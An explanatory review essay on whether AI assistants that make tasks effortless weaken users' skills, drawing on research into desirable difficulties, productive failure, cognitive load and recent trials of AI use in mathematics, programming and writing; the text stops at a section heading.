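# Can AI assistants that make everything easy weaken the people who use them?

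## The worry about help that makes everything easy

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and computer code, give advice and keep people company, on request and within seconds. Because they take over so much mental work, psychologists, teachers and computer scientists have asked whether regular use weakens the abilities people would otherwise exercise. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point to similar worries about older tools, including Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google making us stupid?" and earlier worries about calculators and satellite navigation. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool "offloading".

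Cash and colleagues use the case of a student with a maths problem to finish before class. She can paste the problem into an assistant and hand in whatever comes back, which takes her the least time. She can also read the solution first, ask for an explanation, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. Her teacher may see the same correct answer each time, but Cash and colleagues expect the effect on the student to depend on how she uses the assistant.

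That saving in time and trouble means less friction, which is the effort, delay, difficulty or discomfort that a person meets on the way to a goal, whether or not it does any good. Hunting for a lost textbook and working out which method fits a problem are both friction. The worry is about what happens to people when both disappear together.

### Performance with help and without it

Researchers need to measure both assisted performance, which is how well someone does while help is available, and unassisted performance, which is how well they do once the help is gone. Suppose Ana and Ben can each solve 8 equations out of 20. They practise for a week, Ana with an assistant and Ben alone. During practice Ana gets 18 out of 20 right and Ben gets 12. Then both sit a test with no assistant, and Ana scores 9 while Ben scores 13.

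Ana's drop from 18 to 9 proves very little, since almost anyone does worse without a useful tool, and she has gained a point since the start of the week. The four-point gap between her and Ben on the same unaided test is the important figure, because it estimates how much learning she missed. A teacher who looked only at the practice sheets would have wrongly ranked Ana above Ben. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) similarly warns that doctors' good decisions made with an AI system can conceal a deficit that shows only without it.

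A person who scores low without the assistant may never have formed the ability, because the assistant did the work that would have built it. Medical educators call this never-skilling. Or the person may have had the ability and lost it through disuse, which is called deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill. Greengrass points out that one unaided test may not separate the two cases, and proposes using relearning to tell them apart. People usually recover forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so a doctor who has lost a skill should regain it faster than one who never had it would learn it.

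A person can also keep an ability and not use it. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports an experiment in which about 800 people chose repeatedly between an easier and a harder version of a number task. They took the easier one 65% of the time, even though they could do both, answering correctly 95% of the time on the easy version and 93% on the hard one. Higher-IQ participants chose the easy version slightly more often, so the avoidance was not a sign of weak ability. Someone in this position needs a reason to make the effort, rather than the teaching that a person who never learned the skill would need.

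Disuse probably can't weaken every mental ability. Cash and colleagues separate skills, which people learn by practicing particular tasks, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. They expect complete offloading to hurt skills. They worry less about basic abilities, because decades of attempts to train them have mostly improved only the trained task, and abilities that are hard to improve may also be hard to weaken. This is an argument by analogy, and they leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would have a different effect.

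### Four premises

The general worry, that easy help leaves its users weaker, needs four things to be true:

1. Some difficulties build capacities.
2. Assistants remove those difficulties along with the useless ones.
3. Users neither ration the help nor find the practice elsewhere.
4. The resulting loss matters even while the assistant stays available.

Hardly anyone disputes that some difficulties build abilities, but people disagree about which ones do. People acquire skills by practising them, and research on "desirable difficulties" has found cases where people remember material better after harder practice.

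Whether assistants remove useful difficulties depends partly on how companies build them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) compare an assistant with a human mentor. If a student keeps asking the mentor to solve coding problems, the mentor eventually stops and talks about learning to code. Current assistants, they argue, give instant, complete answers and refuse only on safety grounds. In *Friction Worth Keeping*, the political scientist Andrew Heiss (2026) writes that an event poster, a software package and the answer to a problem set are all now "a prompt away". Some of the work these used to take was incidental, he argues, but the rest was formative because it built skill, taste or judgment.

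It also isn't obvious from outside which burdens can be removed without harm. Greengrass accepts that software can spare a doctor duplicated information and pointless paperwork without loss. But he counts sifting information, handling interruptions and returning to a broken train of thought among the skills a doctor has to keep, even though they also look like avoidable burdens.

The premise about users has the longest research history. Behavioural psychologists of the 1930s and 1940s proposed a law of least effort, which says that animals, including humans, tend to take the less demanding of two routes to the same reward. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites experiments in which people preferred the less demanding mental task even when both options took the same time and carried the same risk of error, and one in which people accepted physical pain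 to escape mental effort. Avoiding effort can be sensible rather than lazy. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* found that participants choosing films put in little effort when every film on offer was attractive, and more when a good one was harder to find and effort was more useful. An assistant that produces an acceptable answer at once reduces the immediate benefit of trying, while the benefit of practice appears weeks later, if the learner notices it at all.

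People tend to avoid effort, but they also often seek it out. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025) observe in *Effort paradox redux* that people run marathons and do crosswords for fun. People can learn to value effort as well as avoid it.

People also seem to use assistants less passively than the worry implies. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude from the spring of 2026. Users accepted the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and in 13% of those with the highest stakes. At every level of stakes, the most common behaviour was to rework it substantially. In about 30% of conversations, the user was not trying to learn anything. The assistant actively taught in 67% of the rest, or a little under half of the whole sample.

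This is evidence against the picture of users who just copy and paste, but it doesn't show whether they learn, because Shao and colleagues studied conversations and didn't test anyone without the assistant. Someone can adapt a report for her office without practising how to write one, or read an explanation without learning it. The sample also left out Claude's agentic products, which do longer tasks with less involvement from the user. Users also differed by country. The assistant taught at about the same rate across 19 countries, but people in countries whose governments scored higher on an index of AI readiness more often tried to understand the output and less often just used it.

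David Krakauer has worked out in a mathematical model what would follow if people did fail to ration their help. In Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, competence *c* means the performance that remains after the tool is gone, and *x* is the share of steps in a task that the user offloads. Competence changes over time at the rate

r(1 − x)(M − c) − μxc

where M is the highest competence that practice with the tool can build, r is the speed of learning and μ the speed of decay. The steps a person does herself push competence up towards M, and the steps she hands over wear it down. Suppose learning and decay run at equal speeds and she always offloads half the steps: her competence then settles at half of M. That would be a tolerable bargain for many people. But in the model *x* does not stay put. Once competence slips below a threshold the temptation to offload rises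 sharply, competence falls further, and the user slides to a state of near-total dependence. Making the tool scarcer again does not bring her back until it is much scarcer than when she fell.

Prior learning protects against the slide. In Krakauer's model, a user who never learned the task collapses once the tool's availability passes about 0.38 of its maximum, while a well-trained user doesn't collapse until about 0.87. If the tool hides how it works, leaving little to learn from, even an expert can collapse. These numbers come from parameters Krakauer chose, and he rates the evidence for two separate stable states as moderate and indirect. The model does show that a small difference in early practice could, in principle, grow into a large and lasting one.

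*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) considers why losing an ability would matter if the assistant is always there. It grants that most people are no worse off for no longer grinding grain or navigating by the stars, but it distinguishes an obsolete task from an obsolete capacity. It argues that the harm from losing a capacity usually appears only when someone must explain, repair, contest or refuse what a system has done. Checking is the clearest example, because spotting a wrong diagnosis or a faulty contract clause takes much the same knowledge as producing a right one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) asks how people can keep that knowledge once automated checking has removed the practice that formed it. The argument is strongest where assistants still make mistakes that people need to catch. It weakens as errors become rarer or machines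 get better at finding them, and the case then has to rest on other reasons for wanting people to be capable.

### "Against frictionless AI"

The best-known recent statement of the worry is *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026), a short article by three psychologists at the universities of Toronto and Yale. They define friction as "the experience of difficulty during goal pursuit", often accompanied by frustration and corrective feedback. They argue that friction improves learning and makes work feel meaningful, and that the awkwardness of dealing with other people sustains relationships.

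They claim that benefit follows an inverted U, rising as friction goes from very low to moderate and falling as difficulty becomes overwhelming, so they do not want as much friction as possible. In their example, a hiker and a chairlift passenger reach the same summit, but the hiker has gained something on the way. On this view, AI does good when it brings an impossible task within reach and harm when it keeps reducing friction below a moderate level. However, the research they cite for the curve's shape concerns effort and the sense of meaning. They propose extending the curve to learning, but give no way to tell how much friction is best for a particular person and task.

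Zohar and colleagues ask whether their argument would also count against washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers, which spare people effort too. They answer that AI is different because it takes over intellectual and creative work, and because it removes so much, including beneficial difficulty as well as the kind of tedium that washing machines removed, which taught nobody anything. The first reason seems weaker, since calculators and search engines also took over thinking, and schools adapted to the calculator by asking pupils to show their working, as Zohar and colleagues mention themselves. Their answer therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI removes beneficial difficulty. This repeats the second of their four premises, and only evidence about what people can do after using AI will settle it.

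They also think the answer changes with age and career stage. People who already know how to persevere and learn from failure can use AI to save time, but younger people risk skipping the experiences that would have taught them. Similarly, they would not deny a chatbot's companionship to an isolated 85-year-old widow, but they worry about an adolescent still learning to make friends. This seems right as a rule of thumb, and it fits Krakauer's result about prior learning. But age only roughly indicates whether someone has the skill in question. Greengrass notes that a senior doctor who meets an unfamiliar illness is in something like a novice's position again, and he suspects that doctors will rely on AI most in those cases.

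### Whether friction is the right word

Jon Ippolito, who teaches new media, thinks the friction metaphor has misled people. In *Does Education Really Require the F-Word?*, Ippolito (2026) argues that friction is not the same as work, effort or stress, even if they usually occur together. When a bartender slides a glass along a counter, part of her push does the work of moving the beer to the customer, and the rest is lost to friction as heat. He would have teachers ask who benefits from a given difficulty. A course designed to weed out weak students benefits administrators, and learning software that only the school uses benefits the school, but students benefit from choosing between rival conclusions to an essay and defending the choice.

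Ippolito goes further than many teachers would and doubts whether young writers still need to master spelling, grammar and paragraph organisation in order to think. He does not claim to have settled this, and asks which of the productive struggles in writing a person can get *only* by constructing sentences and paragraphs.

The objection weakens the inverted U. Zohar and colleagues group difficulty, frustration and corrective feedback together as friction, but these can occur separately. A good tutor can give plenty of feedback with little frustration, while a broken website causes frustration and gives no feedback. If one student struggles with a proof and another with a login page, both could face the same moderate amount of friction, but only the first would learn any mathematics. The objection doesn't affect the four premises, because they are about difficulties that build capacities,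 not friction in general.

Researchers use "friction" to mean different things. Shao and colleagues count anything in a conversation that slows the user down, including the model's misunderstandings, and find it in 49.7% of conversations. They then sort it by whether it led to clarification or learning, or only to confusion and delay. Interface designers use the word for obstacles they add on purpose. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes designs that make people reason about a problem before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs can reduce reliance on bad advice but often make the software more annoying to use.

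Friction in that last sense is easy to add, but adding it can miss the point. The critic Alex Reid, in an essay summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026), objects to any "engineering friction" into courses because he thinks it treats education as a technical problem. A small experiment also gives the designers some reason for caution. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people wrote with a chatbot under six kinds of built-in obstacle. With the obstacles, people consistently felt that the writing was more their own and spent more time and effort on it. Whether they remembered more depended on the obstacle.

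## Which difficulties teach and which only cost effort

To find out which difficulties help people learn, psychologists have made practice harder and tested people again days later. Robert Bjork, of the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for a difficulty that lowers performance during practice but improves later memory or skill. He and his colleague Elizabeth Bjork have since stressed the word "desirable", because many difficulties slow people down without helping them learn.

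### Storage and retrieval

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, distinguish performance, which a teacher can observe during a lesson, from learning, a lasting change that she can only infer. They note that each can happen without the other. Animals that wander through a maze with no reward seem to learn nothing, but when the experimenter adds a reward, they show that they already know the way. People can also improve steadily during a training session and keep almost none of the improvement.

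In the Bjorks' theory, every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, meaning how thoroughly it connects with other things she knows. Retrieval strength is how easily she can recall it now, given the cues around her. A hotel guest can easily recall her room number during her stay, but she forgets it within weeks because it has little storage strength. Current performance depends entirely on retrieval strength, so a teacher may learn very little about storage strength from a good score today.

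*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) describes how storage strength and retrieval strength interact. The better a person has stored something, the more each round of study or recall raises its retrieval strength. That would explain why people relearn forgotten material quickly, which Greengrass's test for lost skills relies on. But the easier something is to retrieve, the less another round adds to storage, so some forgetting between sessions is useful. A person who repeats a new name five times in a row gains little from the fifth repetition, because the name is already in her mind. If she waits until she has half forgotten it, recalling it takes effort and stores it better.

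The best-known desirable difficulties follow from this. Spacing study over several days gives retrieval strength time to fall, so each session adds more to storage strength than it would in one long sitting. Mixing topics, which psychologists call interleaving, works partly the same way, because it puts other material between problems of the same kind. Testing oneself requires retrieval, while rereading only supplies the material again. Generating an answer makes the learner search what she already knows, and the Bjorks think that looking up something one could have worked out wastes a chance to learn. All four help because they make the material harder to retrieve when the learner needs it, which also makes practice slower and more error-prone.

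Mixing different types of practice problems can have a large effect on learning. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor that Bjork and Bjork describe, people learned formulas for the volumes of unusual solids. A week later, those who had practised the solids in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, while those who had practised one solid at a time solved 20%. A student working through a mixed set has to choose the formula for each problem, as she would in an exam, rather than once for a whole block.

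Practising variations of a task can even work better than practising the exact task. Kerr and Booth had children throw beanbags at a target they could not see as they threw. Some practised only at the distance used in the later test, and others only at nearer and farther distances. The children who had never practised at the test distance did better on the test.

Evidence from whole institutions is harder to interpret. Bjork and Bjork praise Florida International University's law school, which rebuilt its teaching around the science of learning, including desirable difficulties. Its bar exam pass rate rose from about fifth among Florida's law schools to first on most of the recent exams. But the school changed many things at once, so its ranking doesn't show how much the difficulties contributed.

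### Rereading, recall and the illusion of competence

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, ran a classic experiment on self-testing. They gave 180 undergraduates a passage of about 260 words, on either the sun or sea otters, and four periods to learn it. One group read the passage in all four periods. Another read it in three and spent the last writing down everything they could remember. The third group read it in one period and wrote down what they remembered in the other three. Nobody received feedback. The students then rated how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. Half of each group took a final recall test after five minutes, and the other half took it after a week.

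| Learning periods | Average number of readings | Expected memory (1 to 7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| 3 reading, 1 recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| 1 reading, 3 recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

Five minutes after studying, rereading looked like the best method. After a week, students who had read the passage three or four times and then tested themselves remembered about 50% more than those who had read it fourteen times. The difference between one self-testing period and three was too small to rule out chance.

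The comparison is flawed because recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods five, so the group with three recall periods spent 35 minutes on the passage and the rereaders only 20. But in an earlier experiment with 120 students, Roediger and Karpicke made every period seven minutes long and compared reading twice with reading once and then recalling. The students who had tested themselves still remembered more after a week (56% versus 42%), so extra time can't explain the whole effect, though it may have enlarged it. The final test also used the kind of recall the self-testers had practised, and a 260-word passage is much simpler than a term of chemistry, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to ordinary courses.

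The group of students that expected to remember the most remembered the least. Psychologists call this kind of mistaken prediction an illusion of competence. Bjork and Bjork explain that rereading makes a text feel familiar, and readers mistake that familiarity for understanding. The open book also supplies cues that they won't have later. They mistake what the Bjorks call retrieval strength, or how easily something comes to mind now, for storage strength, or how well they have learned it.

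Experience doesn't reliably correct the mistake. In another experiment they describe, people studied six paintings by each of twelve artists, with some artists' paintings grouped together and others' mixed. Most people were better at recognising new paintings by the artists they had studied in mixed order. Yet most said after the test that grouping had worked better.

People can make a similar error when the ease comes from outside help. Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* that people who find a task easy with an outside resource may credit their own knowledge for the ease, grow more confident and then rely on the resource more.

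### Trying before being taught

Self-testing works only if the learner has something to retrieve. Manu Kapur, now at ETH Zurich, has studied whether people also gain from attempting a problem before being taught how to solve it. In his method, "productive failure", students try to solve a new kind of problem and then receive instruction that builds on their attempts. "Failure" means only that they usually don't find the accepted solution.

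*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 ninth-grade pupils at a school in Singapore. The pupils had to advise a football club on which of three strikers was the most consistent, based on their goals over twenty seasons, and invent a formula to prove it. All three strikers averaged 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so neither the average nor the range could separate them. A pupil who adds up each season's difference from 14, counting seasons below 14 as negative, gets zero for every player and discovers that the negative signs must be removed. The standard deviation does this by squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. It is 2.4 for the most consistent striker and 2.6 and 3.4 for the others.

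Each group came up with about six solutions to the football problem, but none found the formula for standard deviation. Their teacher then compared the attempts and taught the formula. Other classes with the same teacher had the instruction and worked examples first, then worked on the football problem. On a test the next day, the two sets of pupils calculated standard deviations equally well, but those who had started with the problem were better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does and at adapting the idea to a problem they had not been taught.

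This study assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, to the methods, so differences between the classes could have contributed to the result. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) also reports a randomised experiment, which Kapur published in 2014, in which students worked alone. Some invented their own solutions before the instruction, some studied and judged other students' failed solutions first, and some began with the instruction. The students who invented their own solutions learned most, which fits the Bjorks' point about generating answers. Those who studied other students' failed solutions still learned more than those who began with instruction.

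Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tackled problems before instruction scored on average 0.36 standard deviations higher than students who were taught first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the problem-first groups did better than about 64% of students in the instruction-first groups. The advantage was between 0.37 and 0.58 standard deviations where teachers followed Kapur's design principles closely. These higher figures deserve a little more caution than the overall average, because Kapur was helping to evaluate his own method and the figures depend on a judgment of how closely each study followed it.

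Kapur and Roll themselves set fairly narrow limits on the method. It improves understanding and transfer, but direct instruction works just as well for fluency with a procedure. The evidence is better for secondary-school pupils and older students than for younger children, and there isn't much from outside science and mathematics. They suggest using the method for three to five important concepts a semester rather than in every lesson.

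Help during the first attempt has had little effect on learning. Kapur reports that in one of his own studies, with 109 pupils in three classes, a teacher's hints and prompts during the attempt led to worse results than no guidance. When Loibl and Rummel tried something similar, their prompts improved students' solutions but not their scores on a later unassisted test, so the quality of the solutions was a poor guide to what students would learn. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) pooled 118 comparisons of ways to prepare students for instruction and found no significant difference between attempts with such support and attempts without it (−0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.04).

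### The case for showing people how

Many psychologists think novices should see how to solve a problem before they try it. Kapur quotes one of them, John Sweller, who asks what learners could gain from a search that usually takes a long time and may end in "no solution at all". Sweller's cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. In Fan and colleagues' summary, the task itself imposes intrinsic load, poor materials or instructions add extraneous load, and the effort of organising and connecting ideas creates germane load, which helps learning.

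A novice solving a problem without guidance must keep in mind the goal, her current position and the moves she has already tried. That leaves her little attention for noticing what kind of problem it is. A worked example sets out every step of the solution, so she can study the steps instead of searching for them. In 2006 Kirschner, Sweller and Clark concluded that controlled experiments "almost uniformly" favour showing people what to do when the material is new to them.

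The advantage of step-by-step explanations shrinks as people learn, and eventually it reverses. Familiar material strains working memory much less, because people can recall whole patterns from long-term memory and treat each one as a single item. A beginner in algebra sees four separate operations where an experienced student sees one routine step. Explaining each operation gives the experienced student more to read, and she learns more by solving the problem. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and their colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect.

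Kapur accepts that novices learn little if teachers leave them to discover mathematics alone. But he objects that most of the evidence for direct instruction compares it with problem solving that no instruction followed, whereas his students are taught after they try the problem. He also doubts that novices know as little as the theory assumes. The pupils with the football problem already knew about averages and graphs and had an everyday sense of what "consistent" means.

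Kapur seems right about the comparison. The two positions are also closer than they appear. Kapur and Roll tell teachers to keep calculation light, use everyday language and choose problems that let students progress in small steps, and a cognitive load theorist would give much the same advice. They still disagree about whether a novice should see the method before or after her first attempt. The answer probably depends on whether she already has intuitions that a lesson can build on, as she does about consistency but probably doesn't about the layout of long division.

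### When to help and when to hold back

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software for school mathematics, gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the question of when to give a learner information or help and when to withhold it. Help saves time and stops people floundering, but it can replace the work that would have taught them something. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes the question as a central dispute between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery, and says neither side is likely to be right. It proposes working out how much help suits a particular goal and state of knowledge.

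An early experiment shows why the amount of help may need to change from moment to moment. In Wood and Middleton's study, described by VanLehn et al. (2007), tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most when the tutor kept adjusting the help so that they had just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing children the whole assembly and then asking them to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Three tutors is a very small sample, and a long demonstration may have been more than a small child could remember, but seeing a complete solution did not teach these children to produce one.

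Nadia and Omar are each trying to solve 5x − 3 = 2x + 9. Nadia can solve equations such as 3x = 12 but has never seen one with x on both sides. Omar learned how to solve equations like this last year but hasn't used the method for a month.

Suppose Nadia and Omar each get the full solution: subtract 2x from both sides to leave 3x − 3 = 9, add 3 to get 3x = 12, and divide by 3 to find x = 4. Nadia can follow the steps and see what subtracting 2x achieved. If she then solves 7x + 2 = 4x + 17 by herself, she has probably begun to learn the method. She could have checked her work against a bare "x = 4", but she would have learned almost nothing from it. Omar reads the same solution and finds it obvious. He could have recalled the method with a few seconds' effort, but he didn't have to, so his memory of it is hardly any stronger.

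Now suppose Nadia and Omar get only the hint "Can you get x onto one side?" If Nadia understands that an equation stays true when she does the same thing to both sides, she can use the hint and take the important step herself. Otherwise, she won't know what to do with it. Omar doesn't need the hint yet. It reveals the only decision he had to remember and leaves him with the arithmetic, so a tutor should hold it back until he is stuck.

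With no help at all, Omar recalls the method and finishes in three lines, which is the most useful practice he could have had. Nadia tries numbers instead. The two sides come to 2 and 11 when x is 1, 7 and 13 when x is 2, 12 and 15 when x is 3, and 17 and 17 when x is 4. She has the right answer but no method, and she probably couldn't solve an equation whose solution was 13/7. The gap between the sides fell by three each time, from 9 to 6 to 3 to 0, because the left side grows by five and the right side by two. She may never notice this on her own, but if a teacher now shows her that subtracting 2x leaves 3x, she has already seen in her own numbers where the 3 comes from.

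A tutor who knows both students can choose for them, but people who study alone have to choose for themselves and don't always choose well. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* (Lin and Al-Hada, 2026) describes research in which children had to remember pairs of words and could use an external aid. Children aged about 7 to 11 used the aid too little, even when it would have improved their results, while those aged about 12 to 15 relied on it too much. On-demand help leaves the assistance dilemma to the learner, who decides when to get help and how much.

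### What makes a difficulty desirable

If "desirable" only means that people turned out to learn more, the term doesn't help a teacher plan a lesson. Hodges and Lohse, who study motor skills, therefore looked for features that one can check in advance. In Bjork and Bjork's summary, the difficulty should be relevant to the task, require something the learner isn't already doing, and be one the learner can overcome.

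A difficulty is relevant if it exercises a skill the person will later need to use without help. The football problem was hard because pupils had to decide what consistency is and how to measure it. Doing dozens of long divisions by hand would have made it harder without teaching them more about variability.

Whether a learner can overcome a difficulty depends on what she already knows, so no exercise is desirable for everyone. The Bjorks say that a difficulty becomes undesirable when a person lacks the background to respond to it successfully, though a failed attempt can still help if it brings relevant knowledge to mind before further study. Knabe and Vlach, whose work the Bjorks discuss, expect even children of the same age to differ in attention, memory and prior knowledge, so a study schedule that helps one child may be too demanding for another.

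Feedback or instruction after an attempt matters more when the attempt is likely to fail. Roediger and Karpicke's students got no feedback, but they could recall about 70% of the passage during practice, so most of what they rehearsed was correct. None of Kapur's groups came up with the standard deviation, and without the lesson that followed they would have had only formulas that didn't work.

Difficulty is also worthwhile only if the person wants to remember the material or do the next task alone. Rereading gave the best results on the test five minutes later, and someone who needs a fact once, straight away, loses nothing by using the easier method.

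Even when a difficulty helps people learn, they may refuse it. The Bjorks admit that they once thought, "somewhat naively", that showing students the benefits would be enough to change how they studied. But students face the wrong answers and slow progress right away, before they see the benefits. A student who switches from rereading to self-testing will usually feel that she is doing worse, and she does perform worse for the first few minutes.

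## What people learn when an assistant does the work

A student with an AI assistant can skip the recall and failed attempts that helped people learn in experiments by Roediger and Karpicke and by Kapur. Her practice scores will probably rise, as Ana's did, but only a test taken without help will show what she has learned.

Few studies rigorously measure what people learn when an assistant does the work. A Stanford University repository of research on AI in schools held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. In the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted only 52 with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in their March edition. Some of the 52 are about teachers, and only five of the newly added studies of students took place in American schools. According to Schwartz's summary of the review in the newspaper Education Week, *Is AI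 Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

### Losses in mathematics and programming

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three ways of practising mathematics. The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

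Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but never the full answer.

Pupils with only their notes scored 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. GPT Base raised that to about 42, a 48% improvement, and GPT Tutor raised it to about 65, a 127% improvement. On the exam, the pupils who had practised with their notes scored 32, and those who had used GPT Tutor did equally well. Those who had used GPT Base scored about 5 points lower, at about 27, with a margin of error from about 1 point to 10. People often quote this difference as a 17% loss, which is 17% of the 32 points.

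GPT Tutor therefore more than doubled practice scores, but the exam showed no extra learning. Pupils with GPT Tutor still thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it, and those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

Most of the GPT Base pupils seem to have copied the chatbot's answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base that question, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot's faulty reasoning on a practice problem hurt pupils on the matching exam problem, as it should have if they had studied that reasoning. Its arithmetic and logic errors also lowered practice scores by similar amounts, although pupils knew arithmetic fairly well and should have caught those errors more often if they were checking its work.

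A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would raise practice scores further. But if copying caused the loss, more accurate answers wouldn't prevent it. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the right answers and gave hints instead of revealing them, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of hints. The signs of copying make the hints the more likely reason that GPT Tutor's users avoided the loss.

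Experienced adults can also learn less when an assistant does the work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who wrote code in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete and correct code for both tasks if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

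The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked alone. The difference is large, about 0.74 standard deviations, but its true size is uncertain because the sample was 52 people. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, and some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised what those questions tested. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to break down the scores by type of question, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

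They also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the assistant's users by what they did with it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
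| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no assistant. Their ways of using the assistant seem to have preserved learning without adding to it. The 86% comes from only two people, so it means very little. People also chose their own approach, and better programmers may have been more inclined to ask about concepts. Because Shen and Tamkin assigned access to the assistant at random, their experiment shows that access reduced learning on average, but not that someone who delegates everything would score 65% if she asked about concepts instead.

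### Trials that found no loss

In other studies, people whose AI was taken away then did as well as those who never had it, or better. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to read several sources of information, work out what was wrong and reply with a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

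The assistant improved the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more. Everyone then answered further questions without AI and could earn money for good answers. People who had used the assistant did no worse than people who hadn't, and among people with less education, those who had used it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

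The follow-up came immediately after the task and concerned the same business problem. It asked people to explain the root cause in their own words and recall details from the material. Anyone who had pasted in the email and sent back the output should have struggled, so the result is good evidence against wholesale copying. But people could also name the root cause because the assistant had just told them what it was. Nobody had to diagnose a new problem alone, whereas the Turkish pupils had to solve new equations on their own. Cruces and colleagues themselves treat the follow-up as a check on where the gains came from, not as a general test of whether people had built a skill.

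In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) provide stronger evidence against the worry, because they tested people on new questions and again after a delay. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the computer rooms, chosen at random, allowed AI and had ChatGPT already open. Students in the other rooms could use ordinary web searches and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without help.

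The students without AI answered 56% of the questions correctly, and those with access to AI scored about 7 percentage points higher. A week later both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group was still about 5 points ahead on a new set of questions. Each gap equals 0.27 standard deviations, which would put the average student in the AI group ahead of about 61% of the students without AI. The students hadn't known they would face more tests in the second session, and very few had looked anything up in between.

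They also wrote a second essay that week, without AI. Graders who did not know which group each student was in rated the AI group's essays higher for style and relevance to the question. The AI group's essays also scored higher for overall quality, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules of the test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of their gain on the first day. The rest seems to come from how they spent their time. They worked for as long as the other students, but spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. The gains were smallest among the students with the lowest grades and admissions-test scores, so a class with free access to AI might end up more unequal.

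### Whether learners ration the help

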